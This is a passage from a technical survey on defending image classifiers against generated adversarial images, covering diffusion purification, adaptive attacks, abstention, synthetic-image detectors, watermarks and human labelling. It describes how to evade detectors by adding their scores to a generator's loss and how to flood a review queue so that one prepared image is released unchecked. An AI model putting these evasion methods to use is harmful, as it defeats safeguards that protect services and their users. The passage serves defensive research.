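| DiffPGD | 32.1% | 27.4% |
| ACA | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| APA | 72.5% | 71.2% |

DiffPure more than doubled the error rate on clean photographs. Across all nine attacks in the study, it lowered the error rate for only three, DiffPGD and two versions of APA, and raised it for the other six. (Four of the other cleaning defences have a lower clean error rate than this classifier does alone, so some of the columns may involve a different classifier.)

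The rise above the clean error rate better shows DiffPure's effect on the attacks themselves. DiffPGD added 25.3 points to the error rate of the classifier alone but only 12.0 points with DiffPure, so purification removed about half its effect. For APA, the rise fell from 65.7 points to 55.8. DiffPure probably undid some of that attack, but the extra mistakes it caused on ordinary photographs offset nearly all the gain. For the two recolouring attacks, the rise was *larger* with DiffPure. A denoiser that keeps the broad colours but loses some detail may leave the classifier with less information.

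APA succeeded 71.2% of the time without using gradients from either the classifier or DiffPure. None of these three studies describes an attack that took DiffPure into account. An attacker with a copy of DiffPure could test finished images on it and discard those it stopped. In the *ScoreAdv* test, that would have been only about a fifth of the attack's successful images.

### Attacks that know about the purifier

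Early results for purifiers depended heavily on attackers being unable to compute a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that attackers can often use an approximate gradient instead. The attacker runs the purifier normally but, when computing the gradient, treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This often works because a purified image looks much like the original. If the purifier makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

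Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the images that a GAN can draw, which would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN. They didn't directly defeat the real version because it didn't preserve the images accurately enough. Athalye and colleagues then attacked it using the approximate gradient and succeeded a little under half the time, although the defence had looked close to unbeatable in its own white-box tests.

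DiffPure also proved less robust than first reported. Its long, random chain of denoising steps makes gradients noisy and computationally demanding, and the first evaluations used attacks that handled neither problem well. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023) found that PGD with better gradient estimates and repeated runs considerably reduced the reported robustness. Methods such as Pan and colleagues' reversible denoising steps have also made memory less of an obstacle to these attacks.

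Newer purifiers try to improve the trade-off between removing the attack and keeping the picture. *ADBM* (2025) trains the diffusion model to turn noised adversarial images back into the clean originals, and claims better robustness than DiffPure under stronger adaptive attacks. *Sample-specific Noise Injection for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2025) estimates how far each image is from ordinary data and adds more noise to those farther away. It reports better accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

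Both ideas are sensible for perturbations but less promising for images made from scratch. *ADBM* learns from pairs of attacked and clean images, but a generated image has no clean original. Choosing the amount of noise separately for each image could even help the attacker. A generated image that the defender's model rates as ordinary would get the least noise, so the classifier would be more likely to still misclassify it.

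### Letting the generative model choose the class

A defender can also do without the separate classifier and ask which class best explains the image. By Bayes' rule,

probability of y given x ∝ (probability of x given y) · (probability of y)

so if all classes are equally common, the best answer is the class under which the image is most likely. An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes. A generative classifier models what the images in each class look like, which ought to make it harder to mislead with a detail that has little to do with the class.

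*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott et al., 2018) trains a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, the system searches each model's latent space for the best reconstruction, much as Defense-GAN does, and chooses the digit with the highest estimated likelihood. The paper reports good robustness to several kinds of perturbation. Many of the successful attack images had moved towards the point where people would also hesitate between the original digit and the one the system chose.

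A diffusion model can do the same job by denoising. The defender adds known noise to the image and asks the model to predict that noise, once for each class. The model should predict it best when given the right class, so the defender chooses the class with the lowest

average over t and noise of ‖noise − predicted noise(x_t, t, y)‖²

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) first adjusts the image to make it more likely under the model, which is a kind of purification, and then uses this method. It reports higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than the best adversarially trained classifiers of the time.

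The method takes a lot of computation. With ten classes and 100 noise samples for each, classifying one image takes 1,000 runs of the network. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would take 100,000 unless the defender first ruled out most of the classes. The length and randomness of the calculation also make gradients hard to estimate, so the robustness figures warrant the same caution as DiffPure's early ones.

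Both papers test attacks that alter known images, so their results don't measure how well these classifiers handle generated ones. The classifiers may resist generated images too, because if the attacker asks a diffusion model for a dog and steers it towards "cat", "dog" should still explain much of the picture when the same model is used as a classifier. The attacker would have to make "cat" the better explanation, and might end up with an image that people also call a cat.

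That argument is weaker when the two sides use different models. A generative classifier learns what each class looks like only from its training images. An attacker can tune a generator to draw a 3 in an odd style that people can still read but that the defender's model of 8s fits better than its model of 3s. Dunn and colleagues' loss needs only a score for each class, which a generative classifier provides, so their method would apply almost unchanged wherever the attacker could estimate the gradient.

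## Can the system decline to classify suspicious images?

A system can decline, and this is an easier goal than classifying every image correctly. A classifier that abstains leaves the decision to something else, such as a person or a slower program. Brown and colleagues require only that a system make no *confident* mistakes, so when an image has a clear true label, the system may either give that label or abstain. A system can abstain when the classifier is unsure, the image is unusual, or a machine seems to have made the image. Each of these tests catches some generated images, but an attacker who can compute the test can also tune a generator to pass it.

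### Coverage

A system that always abstains never makes a mistake, so a defender also has to report coverage, the share of ordinary inputs that the system still classifies. Brown and colleagues' proposed contest requires coverage of at least 80%.

Most abstaining systems compute a suspicion score s(x) and decline any image that scores above a threshold t. The defender sets t using ordinary images. If 1% of them score above t, coverage is 99%. Lowering t catches more attacks but declines more ordinary images. An attack succeeds only if the image scores below t and the classifier mislabels it. Adding tests also reduces coverage, since three tests that each decline 1% of ordinary images can together decline up to 3%.

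Coverage leaves out attack images because no defender can set a fixed limit on how many of those the system should decline. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a limit that depends on how much the arriving images differ from ordinary ones, though it can be quite loose:

share of Q declined ≤ share of P declined + total variation distance between P and Q

P is the distribution of ordinary images, and Q is the distribution of images the system receives. If every image it receives comes from a generator tuned to fool the classifier, the distance between P and Q may be close to 1, and the system may decline nearly every image. That is a good result unless a person has to review each declined image.

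Abstaining is more practical when the system can wait for a person to decide. Brown and colleagues mention a home assistant that can ask its owner when it is unsure who should receive a message, but a self-driving car can't wait for somebody to look at the picture.

### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest method is to abstain when the classifier's highest confidence falls below, say, 99%. This catches images near the border between two classes, possibly including some of Dunn and colleagues' digits. But Brown and colleagues point out that classifiers often assign high confidence to blatant errors.

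An attacker can get past a confidence test with at most a small change to the attack. With ten classes, the classifier is 99% confident when the top raw score leads each of the other nine by 6.8. The attacker can require this lead by raising the confidence constant, which Dunn and colleagues left at 0. Song and colleagues' latent search needs no change, because its main loss term keeps falling as confidence in the wrong class rises.

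A defender can also train several classifiers and abstain unless they all give the same class, which is harder for an attacker to evade. In Dunn and colleagues' transfer test, all but one weak classifier typically misread only about 7% of the digits made to fool another classifier, so checking a second classifier would have exposed most of those attacks. An attacker who has the whole ensemble can add up its members' attack losses and tune the generator until they all give the same wrong class. Dunn and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show how much harder it is.

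Goldwasser and colleagues use disagreement between classifiers to obtain a guarantee that covers any images, however far they are from the training data. Their algorithm trains a classifier h on n labelled images and then collects n unlabelled images to be classified. It looks for a second classifier that agrees with h on all the training images but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. The system abstains on the images where the two disagree. It then repeats the search on the remaining images until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the batch.

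The proof assumes that some classifier of the type being searched always gives the true label. That perfect classifier agrees with h on the training images. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the batch, the perfect classifier would disagree with it on those images, so the search would not have stopped. The system also declines few ordinary images, because a classifier that agrees with h on n ordinary images will probably agree with it on most others.

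With high probability, the error rate on the batch and the share of ordinary images declined are each at most about

√(2d · log₂(2n) / n)

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. For d = 1,000, bringing both rates down to 10% takes about 4.6 million labelled images and as many unlabelled ones. Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension, so the guarantee is out of reach for them.

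The guarantee also covers the batch, not each image. An error rate of 10% in a batch of 4.6 million allows 460,000 mistakes, so an attacker who needs only one success is hardly affected. The method is better suited to stopping an attacker who finds one mistake and sends it thousands of times, because the group looks abnormal even if each copy may look normal. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters by mixing many copies of misclassified letters into the batch. A simple version of their algorithm kept accuracy high, and most of the images it declined were the attacker's. The experiment didn't test the distinct images that a tuned generator would produce.

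### How unusual the image is

A defender can also estimate how likely an image is among ordinary ones. PixelDefend, covered in the survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), trains a generative model on ordinary images and scores each new image by the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The defender sets a threshold that only 1% of ordinary images fall below and declines to classify any image that scores lower.

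This should catch images with unnatural texture and crude drawings unlike anything in the training data. It also declines to classify legitimate images of something new. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 receives scans of COVID patients. Abstaining would be right in that case, even though nobody is attacking the system.

Early results on perturbations were encouraging. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) added an extra class for attack images. The new class either caught more than 80% of them or forced the attacker to make changes more than 150% larger. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded ten detection methods by writing a loss for each one that rewarded images for getting past it. For a generator, such a loss could be

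attack loss + λ · max(0, s(g(z, y)) − t)

The second term is zero once the image passes the test, so there is no benefit to making the image look more ordinary after that. A GAN is already well suited to passing the test because its generator was trained to pass a similar one, the discriminator's.

The defender can make the score harder for an attacker to compute by including a secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that depends on a hidden string of bits. The attacker knew the design but not the bits, and had to optimise over guesses. The detector caught 84% to 90% on three sets of small images, less than against attacks that ignored it. If these figures are the share of attack images caught, an attacker could expect one to get through after about six to ten independent tries.

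### Whether a machine made the image

Synthetic-image detectors look for traces that generators leave in images. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built one that filters an image to bring out fine texture, differences between neighbouring pixels and mismatches between colour channels. It also measures how much of the image's detail is in coarse and fine patterns, then estimates the probability that a generator made the image.

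A detector like this tests where an image came from, not whether the classifier mislabels it. It should flag a generated image of a cat even if the classifier labels it correctly, and it may pass a real photograph that the classifier mislabels. This is acceptable for an identity check, where every legitimate image comes from a camera and a generated one is suspicious however it is classified. On a platform where people routinely post generated pictures, the same test would reject images from ordinary users.

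Detectors are much less accurate on images from newer generators. *GenShield* (2026) reports 94.93% average accuracy on a benchmark of older generators. Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, and most were close to 50% accurate, the same as guessing on a set that is half generated and half real. Three caught at most 0.2% of the generated images. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the scores barely separated generated images from real ones.

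For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or edited pictures that had circulated online, often as evidence for false claims, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. They tested ten specialised visual detectors and asked general-purpose AI models to judge the pictures. The table includes their results and those of Ding and colleagues, who tested their own detector on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37.

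| Detector | Test images | Generated or edited images caught | Real images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE, as published | *AIGI-26* | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| FreqNet, as published | *AIGI-26* | 32.6% | 78.1% |
| Ding and colleagues' detector | *AIGI-26*, same generators as in training | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| Ding and colleagues' detector | DailyBench | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Ding and colleagues' detector | Treasure-37 | 84.0% | 52.6% |
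| Average of ten visual detectors | *WildAIGC-Bench* | 27.6% | 88.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best general-purpose model | *WildAIGC-Bench* | 60.0% | 98.4% |

Training on recent images helps detectors, but they lose much of the benefit on new collections. Ding and colleagues' detector was between 65.6% and 81.6% accurate on nine generators absent from its training data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its detector scored 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 76.3% on the much newer GPT-Image-2, and it had trained on neither.

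Some detectors may also score highly on older benchmarks by picking up on something other than signs of generation. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) notes that GenImage, a widely used benchmark, has a compression bias, so a detector can score well by recognising how a file was compressed. The paper recompresses all the generated images to reduce this bias.

Compression and copying can also hide real traces of image generation. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced RRDataset, a test set with images that have been shared several times on social media or redigitized with a printer, scanner or second camera. On this set, the detector in *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) caught 76.74% of generated images in their original form but only 45.36% after redigitization. An identity check that accepts only live camera images may still accept a photograph of a printed fake.

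*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a larger competition with 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration, such as cropping and blurring. The competition ranks detectors by ROC AUC, the probability that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it doesn't measure how many attacks a detector would catch while rejecting only 1% of ordinary images.

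These benchmarks use images from ordinary generators or pictures found in circulation, so they don't measure how well detectors catch images from a generator tuned to evade them. An attacker can add the detector's score to the loss, as with any other test. Ding and colleagues' detector has only about a million parameters, so its gradient takes little computation. Combining detectors may help less than expected, because they miss many of the same images. For 37% of the generated or edited pictures in *WildAIGC-Bench*, at least three quarters of the detectors and AI models labelled the image "real".

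### Watermarks

A watermark is a mark that a generator adds to its images so that others can recognise them later. Some watermarks are visible and easy to remove. Yu and colleagues used two versions of 126 pictures, one with the surrounding post or collage and one cropped to the picture itself. GPT-5.6-sol detected 61.9% of the first version and 34.1% of the second, so it evidently relied on captions, visible marks and other clues around the picture.

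Invisible watermarks are faint patterns that a matching program can find. Yu and colleagues accepted fact-checkers' reports of such patterns as evidence that a picture was generated. But a watermark appears only if the generator applies it. Sixteen of the 26 generators in *AIGI-26* are open models, so anyone who runs one on their own computer can skip the watermarking step, and a GAN that the attacker trained has no such step. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that an image is safe, and even when a watermark is found, it shows only that the image is synthetic. Checking for watermarks could still catch a less capable attacker who generates many pictures with a commercial service and submits the ones that happen to fool the classifier.

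### Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it?

For small perturbations, detection is not much easier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a detector that can return either a class or a rejection. It is robust at distance ε for an image x if it classifies x correctly and gives every image within ε of x either the same class or a rejection. He shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

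1. Run the detector on the incoming image x̂. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the class of x′.

Suppose x̂ is an altered version of x, at most ε/2 away. The search in step 2 must find something, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any x′ it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and therefore at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance and didn't reject x′, so it must have classified x′ correctly.

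The search could take impossibly long, so this classifier isn't practical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computation. A very strong claim about detection therefore deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about classification. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of ℓ2 length 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any in existence, mostly because the designers hadn't tested their detectors against adaptive attacks.

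*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), one of the 12, proposes flagging suspicious inputs for an expert to examine. Its detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks on MNIST with changes of up to 8.9. Tramèr points out that 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed changes that large could swap one digit for another.

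The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from x to x′ by way of x̂ can't be shorter than going directly. It fails without a fixed distance. If the system rejects a strangely drawn 3, the nearest image it accepts might be an 8, and the definition doesn't require the two to share a class. A detector for unrestricted examples could reject every strange digit without identifying it. Abstention may therefore make the unrestricted problem easier in a way that it doesn't for perturbations.

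Letting the system decline can't make the problem easy, though. Suppose a CIFAR-10 system answers 80% of ordinary images correctly and makes no mistake on any image with a clear true label. Changing each colour value by at most 16/255 should almost never change what people see, so the system is a robust detector at 16/255. Tramèr's construction then gives a slow classifier with about 80% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The best classifier in *VanillaBench* has 75.28%. Meeting Brown and colleagues' goal on CIFAR-10 would therefore imply a slow classifier that resists small perturbations better than any on that list.

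In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study arbitrary inputs, where Tramèr's result doesn't apply. They prove that every classification task a program can learn efficiently enough has either an attack or a defence that works against all opponents with less than about the square root of its computation. If that attack or defence used 10¹² operations, the result would cover opponents using fewer than about a million.

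The defence guaranteed by the theorem may be weak. With one choice of constants, it either limits the error rate on attack images to 54% or flags attack images and ordinary images at rates that differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't establish whether recognising photographs is a task with an attack or one with a defence.

### One attack in ten thousand

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary images. A million inputs then include 100 attacks, of which it flags 95, and 999,900 ordinary images, of which it flags 9,999. The share of flagged images that are attacks is

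95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

or about one in 106. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share only to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms matters much more. If the detector flagged 0.01% of ordinary images instead of 1%, nearly half of the flagged images would be attacks.

Current synthetic-image detectors are much further from this. Ding and colleagues' detector caught 87.3% of generated images and wrongly flagged 10.3% of real ones. If all attacks were generated and all ordinary images came from cameras, the detector would flag about 103,000 images per million inputs, and only one in 1,200 of those would be an attack.

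If the service sends flagged images to people and each takes ten seconds to check, the first detector creates 28 hours of work per million inputs and the second 286. Reviewers only have to identify what an image shows, not whether it is an attack. This should be easy, because an unrestricted adversarial example has a clear true label by definition.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also waste the reviewers' time by sending images that the detector will flag. These images don't have to fool the classifier, so an untuned generator may be enough to make them. At the 2019 prices for Google's image recognition service, sending 100,000 images would cost $150 and take about an hour. Reviewers who spent ten seconds on each image would need 278 hours to check them all, which would cost roughly $4,200 at $15 an hour.

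The defender can make it harder for an attacker to fill the queue of flagged images by limiting how much of it any one account can use, and by checking a sample of an account's flagged images before checking the rest. The attacker then needs many accounts, as they would to get around a monitor that looks for suspicious queries. This is better than automatically refusing flagged images whenever the queue is full, which would also turn away ordinary users whose images were flagged by mistake. It is also better than letting the images through unchecked, which would defeat the purpose of flagging them.

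Without such limits, an attacker can flood the reviewers with images to get one carefully prepared image past them. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day would need three and a half days to clear those 100,000 images. If the service releases any image that has waited longer than a day, the attacker only has to send the prepared image last for it to be released without review.

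## How can a defence be tested when the true labels are not known in advance?

People have to label the attack images, or at least a random sample of them, because when the classifier's label differs from the one the generator was meant to produce, the classifier's may be correct. Many studies skip this step, and AI models aren't yet reliable enough to replace human labellers. Even a carefully labelled test covers only the generators used in it, so the tester also has to retune the attack against the finished defence.

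### Bad drawings that look like successful attacks

Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in a share w of its images, and the classifier misreads a share e of the well-drawn ones. If the classifier never gives a wrongly drawn digit the requested label, it disagrees with the request on a share

w + (1 − w) · e

of all the images. A study that doesn't check labels reports this number as the attack success rate. The table shows what happens when w is 10%.

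| Classifier's error rate on well-drawn digits | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 8% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

Error rates reported without checking the generated images' labels are roughly right for a weak classifier but very misleading for a strong one. If a defender cuts the real error rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate falls by less than half. The share of reported attack successes that are real depends on both the classifier and the generator, so a share measured against one classifier is only a rough guide to the share for another.

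The corrected success rate is the reported rate multiplied by the share of misclassified images that people read as intended. In Dunn and colleagues' checks, this share was 80% for tuned generators and 66% for the untuned one. It averaged 58% when the untuned generator's images had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. If a classifier gave a label other than the requested digit to 90% of a generator's images, and 66% of those images did show the requested digit, the true success rate would be 0.90 · 0.66, or 59%.

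Even this correction misses some mistakes. If the attacker requests a 3, people see an 8 and the classifier answers 5, the classifier is wrong by Song and colleagues' definition, but they count the image as a failed attack. A better method is to compare the classifier's answer with people's and ignore the request. This also catches a badly drawn 3 that people read as an 8 and the classifier calls a 3. To find such cases, people have to label some images on which the classifier's answer matches the request, which neither study did.

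### Asking people what they see

Song and colleagues used digits and a female/male split of faces because they expected workers to find Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 more ambiguous. The workers' majority votes were 99.6% accurate on ordinary MNIST digits, which shows that the workers were competent but doesn't show that the generated digits were clear. In the tests on the two certified classifiers, the workers rejected about half of the generated 1s. Leaving out the 1s would raise the overall success rates from 86.6% to 90.8% and from 88.8% to 92.3%, so an attacker who can choose which digits to generate does better than the average.

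The number of votes per image also affects the measured accuracy. If workers make mistakes independently, a majority of five can be right 99.6% of the time even when each worker is wrong about 8% of the time. Dunn and colleagues report the average share of correct labels, not a majority vote. With an 8% error rate per worker, about 87% of their digits would have to be good for 80% of the answers to match. Part of the gap between their 80% and Song and colleagues' 88.8% against the same classifier may therefore come from how the workers' answers were combined. The effect would be smaller if workers' mistakes were concentrated on a few hard digits, as seems likely.

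Fazlija and colleagues argue that earlier human studies, including Song and colleagues', offer no statistically significant insights. They are referring to whether people can tell that an image has been altered, which is harder to measure than whether its label is right. But for labels, Song and colleagues had 10,000 images per certified classifier, so the sampling error of the 88.8% is about 0.6 percentage points. The screening that Fazlija and colleagues use would still improve a label check. Their participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understood the task, and later checks identified those who weren't paying attention.

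The wording of the question also affects the answer. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on generated pictures with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style. Its labellers see the intended class and choose between "class", "partly class" and "not class". "Partly class" is for pictures that seem to fit once the labeller knows the class name, but might not show that class at all. In a test of attacks, telling labellers the intended class would favour the attacker. Song and colleagues avoided this by showing all the possible labels, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too many to read for every picture. A reasonable compromise would be to offer the requested class, the classifier's answer, a few similar classes and "none of these", in random order.

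*AT-GAN* uses red borders to mark some of its generated sample images as unrealistic, which supports Dunn and colleagues' objection that its labels were not checked. The paper also gives some indirect evidence that the labels are right. Wang and colleagues applied t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a flat map, to 5,000 ordinary images and 5,000 generated ones. The classes formed separate clusters, as they do for real images. This test would probably have exposed a generator that usually drew the wrong digit, but it can't show whether people would read a particular 4 as a 9.

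*Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) makes the same assumption about text-to-image models, stating that generated pictures "inherently carry accurate labels" from their prompts. That may be good enough for correcting a noisy training set, where a few mislabelled pictures do little harm. But an attack searches for images on which the classifier and the prompt disagree, so it collects the mislabelled ones. Prompts can also fail often. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), people judged that 59.8% of the tested concepts were present whether the prompt asked for them or ruled them out.

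Label checks still aren't a standard requirement. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys 50 papers, 18 of them on attacks against image classifiers. It compares attacks by success rate, transfer to other models, number of queries, text fluency and ability to evade defences. Its eight-question quality checklist includes no question about whether people confirmed the true labels, though this may be partly because the survey is mainly about language models.

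### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues designed their 2018 contest around human labels. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. People can do this for almost any clear picture, and ordinary classifiers can do it perfectly on normal test images. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that attackers could submit any image of either class, including photographs, 3D renderings and the output of generative models.

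At least three people would judge each submission, rating separately whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, on a scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". "Definitely" meant that the judge was confident no other judge would disagree. An image counted only if every judge answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it couldn't be a toy or a drawing, although photorealistic renderings were allowed. These rules make the true label very reliable, but they exclude some images that everyone can recognise, such as a cartoon bicycle, so a defence could win the contest and still misclassify those images.

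Defenders had to publish their code and trained models. To enter, a defence had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images without error, withstand all earlier attack images, and process at least one image a minute on one graphics card. It could abstain on any attack image, but one confident mistake would break it. Each attacking team could submit ten images a day. The organisers would publish the submissions every week and pay a small prize to any team that broke a defence that carried a prize. The first such defence to survive for 90 days would win half the total prize money.

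A single mistake by the judges could therefore decide the contest. One team could submit 900 images in 90 days. If the judges unanimously gave the wrong label to one image in 1,000, the chance of at least one such error among the 900 would be 59%, and even a perfect defence could lose. The plan allowed defenders to appeal to a review board, which could call in more judges. Before awarding the main prize, the board would also check every image the judges had rejected, in case one of them was a valid attack.

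The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks on known photographs. One attack used SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, to make small pixel changes to 1,000 images. Another produced 1,000 shifted or rotated images, and a third produced 100 images by following the boundary between the classes. With 20% abstention allowed, an ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet got 92.2% of the shifted and rotated images right, but only 1.6% of the SPSA images and 4.0% of the boundary images. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test. The organisers said they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the main contest, but they appear never to have held that contest.

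The warm-up didn't test the difficult part, because every image was an altered photograph with a known label. Nobody had to judge what an image showed, and no image came from a generator. Brown and colleagues had also shown that a trivial defence could stop both pixel attacks by adding a little random noise to the image and always reporting complete certainty. The noise keeps moving the boundary that one attack tries to follow, and the all-or-nothing output hides the gradient that SPSA tries to estimate. A perfect score in the warm-up therefore couldn't prove that Qin and Uesato's classifier was better than this trivial defence, though it may have been far better.

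### When people did the scoring

A later competition did use human scoring, but only for attacks on fixed classifiers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100 teams edited photographs that the target classifiers had labelled correctly. Two early stages used automatic scores that combined the attack success rate with measures of how natural the images looked and how close they were to the originals. The finalists then submitted their attack programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 photographs the teams hadn't seen, so that teams couldn't pick their best pictures by hand.

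Five people compared each successful attack image with its original. If most of them thought the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise it scored up to one point, depending on its visual quality.

| Team | Success rate, first stage | Success rate, second stage | Final human score, out of 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvRandom | 87.0% | 82.8% | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.1% | 76.0% | 2,114 |
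| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8% | 76.6% | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.1% | 80.0% | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.3% | 80.0% | 1,805 |

GoodAdv had the lowest success rate of the five in both automatic stages but came second when people did the scoring. Advers had the highest success rate in the first stage but came fourth in the human scoring. However, the final score also penalises ugly images, so it doesn't show how many images kept their true labels. An attacker trying to get past a filter may not care about ugliness. Judging was also easier than it would be for images made from scratch, because the judges could compare each picture with the original.

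### Can an AI model do the labelling?

A vision-language model could label thousands of images cheaply, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it is asked. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a model judged whether answers to questions about images were correct. It agreed with people on 99.0% of 300 cases, and in the other three it rejected an answer that people accepted. But that model was given the correct answer, whereas a model labelling generated images has to supply it.

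The results are worse when the judge has to interpret the picture itself. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used a judge to find "mirages", answers that describe something the model wasn't shown. The judge caught 95.7% of the mirages that people had identified, but people agreed with only 60.4% of its mirage labels. People found mirages in 39.4% of the original model's answers and in 34.8% and 22.4% of the answers from two retrained versions, but its errors led the judge to rank both retrained versions as worse than the original.

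The study of prompts that rule something out had even lower agreement. It sorted cases into five categories with an automatic metric, and people chose the same category only 42% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.09. It is defined as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement, so the metric added very little.

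Fazlija and colleagues suggest using GPT-4o only as a first screen for images that look altered. It consistently flagged images from four of six attacks, while people could tell that images from all six had been altered. The screen could save the cost of a human study when an attack is obviously poor, but passing it is weak evidence that the images would look unaltered to people. Even a model that detects alterations may get the class wrong.

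An AI judge is also particularly unreliable on attack images. Writing about language models, Rando and colleagues warn that attacks can fool the judge too, and that a defence can score almost perfectly just because its filter resembles the judge. The same could happen with images, since adversarial examples made against one network often fool others. If the classifier calls a police car a taxi and the judge makes the same mistake, the test counts the answer as correct. Hu and colleagues' automatic checks measure a picture's quality and its similarity to an ordinary picture of the same thing, but a picture could score well on both and still show the wrong class.

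A judge can still reduce the work if people check random samples of both the cases it accepts and the cases it rejects. Suppose it examines 1,000 apparent mistakes by a classifier and accepts 900 as real. If people then find that 85% of a sample from the 900 are real, as are 30% of a sample from the 100 it rejected, the estimate is 900 · 0.85 + 100 · 0.30 = 795 real mistakes. The judge's errors no longer bias this estimate, though it has some sampling error.

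### What 300 images can prove

Suppose a tester draws n random images from one generator, people label them, and the classifier makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate on that generator's images is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a defended classifier makes no mistakes on 300 test images, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. Images without a clear true label don't count, so if people reject 60 of the 300, the limit rises to 1.25%. To show that the classifier misclassifies fewer than one image in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 images without a mistake.

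This limits only the average for that generator. The classifier could fail on a much larger share of the 1s, and an attacker with a copy of the classifier can discard the images that don't fool it before sending any. The result also doesn't cover the same generator after further tuning, because the retuned generator draws from a different set of images.

To learn about retuning, the tester has to sample generators as well as images. If 20 independently tuned generators all fail to beat the defence, the tester can conclude by the same calculation, with 95% confidence, that at most 14% of generators tuned in that way would succeed. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 generators, all of which must fail. Testing more images from the same generator can't replace more tuning runs. The limit also covers only generators tuned by the tester's method, and a real attacker may have a better one.

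### A protocol for new defences

According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. A useful test against generated images would need at least these steps:

1. Fix the whole defence, including any purifier, detector and abstention threshold, and give the attackers a complete copy.
2. Attack it with several kinds of generator, such as latent search, a tuned GAN and a diffusion model. Retune each one against the finished defence, with every part of the defence included in the attack loss. Run PGD as well, because a defence against generated images is of little use if small perturbations still work.
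3. Sample images at random from each generator, without picking out good ones. Have several people label each sampled image without telling them which class the attacker requested, and let them answer that it shows none of the classes. Mix in ordinary images to check the labellers.
4. Count a failure whenever the defence gives a class that differs from people's label. Report the rate for each generator and each class, including the worst, with its sampling error.
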